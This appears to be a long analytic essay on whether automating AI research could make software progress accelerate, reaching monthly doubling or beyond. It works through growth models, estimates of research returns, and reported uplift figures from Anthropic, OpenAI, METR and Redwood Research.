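Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the first row, the number of papers needed triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The middle row shows exponential growth, with each doubling taking the same time. In the last row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

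The simplified version of Solomonoff's argument fits the same model with λ = 1 and β = 0, so every doubling halves the time to the next. This is an extreme case of acceleration because β = 0 means that ideas never get harder to find.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that labour rises in proportion to software quality. Tadepalli's doubt that many students could replace one outstanding researcher applies here too. Extra copies of the same AI may be worth less than the model assumes, while gains in capability may be worth more, as Chan and colleagues point out. Ord adds that AIs doing research could choose to work on making themselves cleverer, so progress might be faster than the model predicts.

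### From 4.5 months to one month

To estimate how fast the loop could run, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes r about 1.39, although the estimates are uncertain enough that r could be below 1. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long algorithmic efficiency now takes to double.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

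| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and conclude that progress would be more than ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any limits from computing power or data.

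The acceleration in this example is sensitive to the assumption that useful research labour grows in proportion to software quality. If doubling software quality raised useful research labour by less than about 65%, instead of 100%, each doubling would take longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues don't calculate when the doubling time reaches one month, but their numbers are enough to work it out. Let D0 be the length of the first doubling and D1 the length to be reached, and let q be the factor by which each doubling shrinks. The lengths are D0, D0 × q, D0 × q² and so on. Adding up this series until the next term is D1 gives

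time needed = (D0 − D1) / (1 − q), where q = 2^−(λ−β)

In the example, 1 − q is about 0.237. Shortening the doubling time from 4.5 months to one month then takes 3.5/0.237, or about 15 months. Shortening it from a year to one month takes about 46 months. These figures are for software alone. If training compute also kept doubling every 5.2 months, effective compute would reach a one-month doubling time about a month before software did.

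Two fields with the same r can accelerate at very different rates, because r is the ratio of λ to β, while acceleration depends on the difference between them. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but halves the difference, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | Months until software doubles monthly | Improvement in software by then | Months until the model reaches infinity |
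|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 15 | 47x | 19 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 220x | 26 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 2,200x | 36 |

The third column may matter more than the second. Software has to become 47 times as good before it doubles monthly if λ = 1.4, but about 2,200 times as good if λ = 0.7. The lower λ gives far more opportunity for the easy improvements to run out first.

A λ of 1.4 is also odd. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The original version of the economic model, as Ord describes it, caps λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Solomonoff argued that AI might be different because human scientists exchange ideas through speech, a narrow channel, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information. A machine n times as large might therefore be much more than n times as productive. But the estimate of 1.4 comes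 from human researchers, who had no such advantage. Their computing power was also growing rapidly, so the estimate may include gains that came partly from the chips. If r really is 1.39, the lower rows of the table therefore look more realistic than the first.

### Why the model doesn't stop at one month

In the central example, the doubling time keeps falling after it reaches a month. In the model, software reaches infinity at about 19 months, only four months after it starts to double monthly. The doubling time stays between 0.8 and 1.25 months for less than two months, so the model doesn't predict a year of monthly doubling.

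Infinite progress is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than a doubling every month. A model that eventually fails can still be useful. Ord compares the model's infinity to those in physics, which mark where a theory breaks down and some new effect must take over. For the doubling time to stay near one month, that effect would have to appear just as the doubling time reached a month, and be strong enough to stop the acceleration without reversing it.

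One candidate is the speed limit that Ord expects the generation time to impose, which these equations leave out by treating that time as zero. Another is a gradual fall in r, which Chan and colleagues expect as software approaches its physical limits. Growth would then be fastest when r fell to 1, and the doubling time would hardly change around that point. Software could double roughly monthly for some time if its shortest doubling time happened to be about a month, but the model gives no reason to expect one month rather than one week or three months.

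Forethought suggests that people might also hold the pace steady by tightening restrictions on AI research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Progress could then be close to exponential on average, even though r was never exactly 1.

### The jump when AI researchers arrive

Besides compounding, in which better software leads to more research labour and then to better software, full automation could shorten the doubling time by adding a large number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues leave this out of their central example, which begins with today's 4.5-month doubling.

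AI could greatly increase the amount of labor that goes into AI research. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that lasted up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That figure could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers who now work at the leading companies.

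The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, but Forethought explains why the first ones might cost much more. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. The jump would then start small and grow as the software became cheaper to run.

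In the model, the growth rate is proportional to E^λ. If research labour suddenly becomes m times as large, the doubling time is divided by m^λ. This gives the increase in labour needed to reach monthly doubling at once:

| λ | Starting from a 4.5-month doubling time | Starting from a 12-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20x | 144x |
| 0.7 | 9x | 35x |
| 1.0 | 4.5x | 12x |
| 1.4 | 3x | 6x |

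Even with λ = 0.5, where extra researchers help relatively little, 20 times the labour would cut a 4.5-month doubling time to one month. A 20-fold increase is small compared with an estimate of millions of AI researchers. Forethought likewise guesses that the extra labour could cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two.

With λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would make software double about every four days, which is hard to believe. In practice, most of those researchers would be waiting for computing power to test their ideas, and the model doesn't include that delay.

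Since r plays no part in this calculation, the jump could produce monthly doubling even if r is below 1, but that pace wouldn't last. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

That example has λ = 1. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.7, β is also smaller, and each doubling takes only 16% longer than the last. Starting from one month, the doubling time stays below a month and a half for about three months. Seven doublings occur in the first year, a 128-fold improvement, and the doubling time returns to 4.5 months after about 22 months. A low λ therefore makes monthly doubling fade more slowly when r is below 1, although it delays monthly doubling when r is above 1.

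If r is above 1, compounding starts from the faster pace the jump created. With the central example's exponents and a one-month first doubling, the model reaches infinity after about four months instead of 19.

Companies are automating research bit by bit, so the extra labour will arrive gradually. Forethought expects progress to speed up well before full automation, because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do. By the time AI can do all the research, some of the increase in labour will already have happened, and the doubling time may be well below 4.5 months. Dividing that shorter doubling time by the effect of the whole increase would count some of the labour twice.

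## Do research gains keep up as ideas get harder to find?

In most industries that economists have studied, research has become steadily less productive. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compares research effort with results in several fields. The density of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

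The value of r depends on both how much research effort grew and how much chips improved. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Transistor density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so r for chips is about 5. If denser chips had supplied all the research labour themselves, in proportion to their density, each doubling would have come sooner than the last, because chips improved much faster than ideas got harder to find.

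Across the US economy as a whole, by contrast, research gains have not kept up. Using the same data, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rose 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input rose 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues had estimated. With an r that low, a feedback loop would fade quickly.

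These well-known figures are uncertain, partly because research input and US productivity rose almost in step, which makes it very hard to tell what caused what. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ, the effect of extra labour, from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They couldn't even rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that research input had no effect on productivity. Other critics object that the results for chips change under different but reasonable measures of research effort. The value of r probably also differs a lot between fields, so the figures for other industries are weak evidence about AI.

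### How researchers estimate r for AI

The simplest method is the division used above, which works when efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates for long enough.

Forethought collected estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it halved every four to six months, for the board game Go every four months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. In the Dota case, efficiency doubled in less than a month, but the figure comes from a rough analysis of a short period. For language models, Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running them. It judged that the number of researchers had probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would put r above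 1.

Software does not usually improve rapidly, though. In one broad survey that Forethought cites, close to half of the algorithm families saw basically no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades. Switching to a very different kind of AI could therefore change r.

Computer chess has much better data. Published ratings for successive versions of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, go back to 2013, and its developers record how many tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency and used the number of tests as the research input. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full growth model to the data, r was only 0.83.

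The simple ratio overstated r almost threefold because it includes improvement that didn't depend on growth in testing. Stockfish would have kept improving, at a slowing rate, even if the number of tests had never risen. The better estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be 1 or slightly higher. The input is also unusual because it is measured in computer tests rather than people.

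Other fields have no such record, and usually have only one average growth rate for efficiency. For these, Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that growth rate and the number of people publishing papers in the field. Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using the number of papers as the input. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The table includes their intervals as Chan and colleagues report them.

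| Field | Central r (Erdil and colleagues) | 90% interval (Erdil and colleagues) | 90% interval (Ho and Whitfill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | – | – | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | – |

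Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the intervals reach below it. Within AI, language models are the exception, and they matter most here. But an interval like this covers only the uncertainty within the model, and we can't tell from a single growth rate whether the model is right. Some of the inputs are also very rough. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers combines a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of chips.

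### How much the choice of input matters

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't count papers. They took the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025 and weighted each by its share of research spending, which was about two thirds for computing power. With their figures, we can see how much r changes when the inputs or the measure of progress change. The last two rows of the table below use Epoch AI's best guess and range for software progress across the whole of training.

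| Growth in software efficiency | Research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | Staff only (2.3x a year) | 1.3 |
| 3x a year | Staff and computing power (3.2x a year) | 0.96 |
| 10x a year | Staff and computing power | 2.0 |
| 2x to 50x a year | Staff and computing power | 0.6 to 3.4 |

Cunningham and colleagues used the same method and set r at 1, because they put growth in both efficiency and research effort at about 3x a year. They chose the figure for research effort partly because companies don't publish how they divide their spending, so their value of r is a reasonable placeholder, and its falling exactly on the threshold isn't significant.

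### Which way the errors point

A count of papers or their authors could make r look too high or too low, depending on how fast the uncounted research grew. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers would miss. If the missing fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, so did total effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill think this is likely for measures based on AI companies, which leave out slower-growing academic research. Paper counts could instead make r look too high, because they miss much of the secret work at companies, where staff numbers have grown quickly.

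Measuring software quality by training efficiency probably underestimates r, because it leaves out most of the progress in later training and in the tools that let models act as agents. In the table, raising the rate of progress from 3x to 10x a year doubles r. The loop would also be stronger than these estimates imply if gains in ability are worth more than extra AI researchers. But intelligence itself, if anyone could measure it, may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case an r calculated for intelligence could be lower.

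The most serious error in the other direction comes from computing power, because some gains that seem to come from better ideas were possible only with a fast-growing supply of chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

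Ho and Whitfill quantify this by supposing that labour and experimental compute both contribute to research, with compute contributing two thirds, and that more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. After full automation with a fixed stock of chips, only labour would grow. Each doubling of AI labour would raise research effort by only a third of a doubling, which means dividing every estimate of r by three. All of their central values then fall below 1.

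The two largest corrections therefore partly offset each other. Counting all software progress roughly doubles r, and holding chips fixed divides it by three. Together they lower r from 0.96 to about 0.67. For r to reach 1, compute could contribute at most about half of research effort if software improves 10x a year, or about a sixth if it improves 3x a year.

On present evidence, r is more likely to be below 1 than above it if the stock of chips is fixed, which makes the 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example look optimistic. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on a company's spending as a guide to what research needs. AI researchers with few chips might find methods that need less testing, which human researchers have had little reason to look for while chips were plentiful. Even if r is below 1, monthly doubling could still happen temporarily when a large AI workforce first arrives.

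The average λ of 1.4 is above the usual theoretical limit of 1, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that suggests extra researchers add less and less. But the data leave λ very uncertain. For computer vision, their central value is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02.

Overestimating λ doesn't necessarily distort r, because estimates of β are usually too high as well and the ratio stays about the same. It does exaggerate how quickly progress would accelerate, and it may push r up a little. When λ is small, a field takes longer to settle into steady growth, so a few good early years can look like a lasting trend. Simple division was least accurate for chess, which has a λ of 0.39.

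### When AI agents do the optimising

All of these estimates come from research led by people, and the growth model assumes that AI labour will behave the same way. METR (2026) tested part of that assumption in *Expenditure horizon*, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. People had already worked on the problem for a long time, so it resembles the well-explored parts of AI research.

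METR estimated how much training speeds up per dollar spent on people and per dollar spent on AI agents. Based on interviews with contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents' costs included running the models and the computing power for their experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same speedup. Agents achieve more for the money below that budget, and people achieve more above it.

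Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the best expenditure horizons, the point at which people become better value, were in the low four figures. Human effort on the contest so far is estimated at $250,000. At $2,500 per 1%, an agent had sped up training by only one or two percent when it reached such a horizon.

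*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation, comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, and after that, adding more robots of the same height helps little. A post about the same idea, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, loosely estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem as far as a professional would in about a month. After that, the agents needed a stronger model or better supporting software to make further progress. Two agents would not match two people, even though one agent might match one person for a week.

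This is a problem for the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. If better software only makes agents cheaper to run, a company gets more agents of the same ability, and the extra labour soon adds almost nothing. The feedback loop can still work if better software makes the agents more capable. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar view, and treat the feedback from running more agents as weak at present.

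Running out of easy improvements also doesn't settle the value of r across generations of models. Suppose one engineer works full time on a problem, a new model arrives every three months, and each model adds a month's worth of progress beyond what the engineer would have made alone. The work then advances four months' worth every three months, a speed-up of a third. If the next model adds two months' worth and the one after that adds four, progress accelerates even though each model eventually stops finding improvements. Whether this happens depends on how much more progress each new model can make than the last, which the NanoGPT study wasn't designed to measure.

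The results are also old for this field. METR tested models from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but not Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and companies have released stronger models since. The Decoder notes that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, both of which should raise its expenditure horizon. The published curve for agents also comes from a single run. The study is good evidence that agents' returns fell off quickly in the first half of 2026, but much weaker evidence about the agents companies use now.

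### An experiment that would narrow the range

More years of the same historical data won't help much, because research effort, computing power and software quality have all been rising together. An experiment could vary them separately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, which they note would be cheaper with AI agents than with teams of people. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

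Assigning budgets at random would show how much research depends on labour and how much on chips. Quadrupling the labour should make progress about seven times as fast if λ is 1.4, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.5. Even a fairly small trial could detect that difference.

Estimating r also requires β, so some teams would have to start from older software and others from the latest version. If β is 1, a team that starts with software four times as efficient should improve it at a quarter of the rate. The NanoGPT contest would suit this well because its past records are public. For the same reason, though, the later solutions may be in recent models' training data. If the models reproduced those solutions, the older software would look easier to improve than it is.

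The experimenters would then need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models to see whether it produces ideas that the last could not. They would also need to test the resulting methods in larger training runs, since an improvement that works only on a small model does little to advance the most capable models. Only a few companies have enough computing power for those runs.

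## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Those experiments are only proposals for now, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours that agents run, and it takes several more steps to work out how much faster AI improves as a result.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

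Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Agents gained far less in the NanoGPT contest, probably because its code was already heavily optimised, whereas code that a person can speed up fourfold in a day still has a lot of room for improvement.

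In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, for the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

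Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to go off course, and showed various models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's proposed next step with the person's. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. The rise between models is more informative than the scores themselves. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

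Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. This share is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% had taken people no time, and they had spent the hours they saved on the other 74%, output would have risen by about 35%. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true gain could be larger.

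OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, reports that until June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown a lot.

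OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. People still provide most of the direction. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what the agents produce. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to increase as much as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because the parts of research that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

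### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out in July 2026 what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for uplift. (Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusions.) Coding is only part of a researcher's job, along with thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding took up a share β of the time before AI, and nothing else has sped up, a standard economic model gives

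uplift = (increase in code)^β

Kwa takes β to be about a half, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The uplift is between 2.75 and 2.9 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by about 23 times for total code output to reach eight times its earlier level. If it is a good substitute, they would be spending most of their time on coding, and a speed-up of about five times per hour would be enough.

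The weak point of Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, lowers the estimate to about 2.

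People also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that shows how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because so much of the extra code has little value. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

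Later figures suggest that code output is becoming a worse guide to uplift. Anthropic's securities filing in October put the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that would imply an uplift of 6.7, more than double the figure for the previous quarter. It is much more likely that the extra lines were worth less.

### What researchers say about their own speed

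A randomised trial should give better evidence than counting lines. METR ran one in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on only some tasks, chosen at random. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial had only 16 developers, and the tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. Kwa reports that developers have become so attached to AI that METR couldn't run a trial to measure how much it speeds them up now.

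The gap of 40 percentage points between belief and reality still matters, because most of the newer evidence is self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become. Value is closer to what drives research. The two differ when people use AI for tasks that it makes easy but that don't matter much.

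The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4x and 2x. It also asked one of these questions about other years. The median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

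The highest well-known estimate comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. It thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February risk report, and concluded that the results were little evidence about overall risk.

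Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold uplift from AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thinks an uplift that large is very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess is about 1.55x, and it believes well-informed Anthropic staff would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

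| Estimate, spring 2026 | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic | 1.55x |
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4x to 2x |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | about 2.5x |
| METR survey, speed | 3x |
| Anthropic staff poll | 4x |

The two highest figures are the kind of self-report that is most often too high, and METR's distinction between speed and value could explain much of the gap between them and the other figures. The best estimate of Anthropic's uplift in the spring seems to be 1.5x to 2.5x.

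### From uplift to the overall pace

Faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments, so a given uplift speeds up research by less than the same factor. Redwood Research suggests this rough rule for the speed of research:

research speed = uplift^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If experimental compute stays the same, an uplift of 4 makes research 2.15 times as fast. AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

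The same rule gives two estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress, but they are compatible because they refer to different kinds of progress. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5x would double the speed of research on algorithms. Redwood Research estimates that about 5x (5.3x by the formula) would double the speed of all AI progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs.

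Both depend heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. An exponent of 0.3 would raise the uplift needed to double overall progress to 21x, and 0.7 would lower it to 3.7x. Redwood Research also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about 8x. Anthropic said in April that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If it was seeing 4x, that would mean 40x, which Redwood Research thinks is far too high.

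Doubling effective compute every month would require much more than doubling the pace. The next table applies Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. In the first column of results, software provides two thirds of the growth in effective compute. In the second, it provides only about 40%, based on the earlier growth rates of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency and 5x a year for training compute.

| Goal | Uplift needed if software provides two thirds | Uplift needed if software provides 40% |
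|---|---|---|
| Double the overall pace | 5.3x | 9.6x |
| Cut the doubling time from 3.1 months to one | 13x | 27x |

The 9.6x is close to Cotra's estimate of about tenfold. For effective compute to double every month, researchers would have to become 13 to 27 times as productive, compared with roughly twice as productive in the spring. Redwood Research trusts its rule only for increases below about 30x, so the 27x is near that limit.

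Anthropic's own statements about the speedup changed quickly during 2026. In April, it said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the August report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

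METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. It based this on eleven weeks of work there, which included about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

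If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Working backwards from that with Redwood Research's rule gives an uplift of about 4. The figure that looked too high in March may therefore have been about right by October. But when METR included models from all developers, the pace had risen only 1.4-fold, which gives an uplift of about 2 by the same calculation. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. In the second case, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

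### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The pace of AI progress could double without continuing to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more useful each new model would have to be for progress to keep accelerating. Their calculation measures ability with the ECI and has three steps.

A regression across models shows that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or by 4.5 points per doubling. The calculation assumes that the returns to research effort, r, equal 1, so research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep the same pace. It also assumes no growth in staff or chips, so better models have to supply all of the extra effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 ECI points is enough to double research effort, which is a growth rate of 1/6.5, or about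 15%, per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear uplift at that time. For the later uplift they use the 4x from Anthropic's poll, though they think it is very likely an overestimate. The gain per point is then

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

This is well short of 15%. Over 16 points, a self-sustaining loop would have needed nearly a twelvefold increase in research effort.

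Some of the assumptions behind the 9% figure seem to make it too high. METR's survey respondents thought they already had an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, and using that as the starting point lowers the gain to 7% per point. More importantly, the 4x refers to staff output, while the threshold is for total research effort, which includes computing power. With Redwood Research's exponent, 4x the staff output is only 2.15x the research effort, or about 5% per point. With the same exponent, 2.5x the staff output gives about 3%.

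The threshold is also uncertain, because both numbers in its formula, 1/(6.5 × r), are uncertain. If software improves 10x a year instead of 3x, r is about 2 and the threshold drops to 8%. The original 9% would then be above it, though the corrected 5% would still be below. The correction to 5% already holds the stock of chips fixed, so r doesn't need to be reduced for that again. The 6.5 also depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise ability exactly as much as more training compute does, which may not hold for algorithms that, like the transformer, help most in big training runs.

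Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over a period that began when models were barely useful, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the agents had become much more valuable. But the people METR surveyed expected smaller gains in the next year than in the last.

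Companies could check this with each release. Opus 4.8 is one ECI point above Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a staff poll, but it might show up in a controlled comparison with enough tasks.

A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress while people keep adding researchers and chips. Let f be the strength of the feedback, which is r × 6.5 × the gain per point, so that the loop sustains itself when f reaches 1. With r = 1, each doubling of effective compute comes back as f of a doubling in algorithmic efficiency. If staff and research chips would raise research effort 3x a year by themselves (1.6 doublings), and training compute grows 5x (2.3 doublings), algorithmic efficiency settles at

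doublings a year = (1.6 + 2.3 × f) / (1 − f)

Adding the 2.3 doublings from training compute gives the growth of effective compute.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | f | Eventual doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0% | 0 | 3.1 months |
| 2.5x uplift, corrected for computing power | 3% | 0.20 | 2.4 months |
| 4x uplift, corrected for computing power | 5% | 0.31 | 2.1 months |
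| 4x uplift, uncorrected | 9% | 0.56 | 1.3 months |
| Steady monthly doubling | 10% | 0.67 | 1 month |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 1 | Keeps shrinking |

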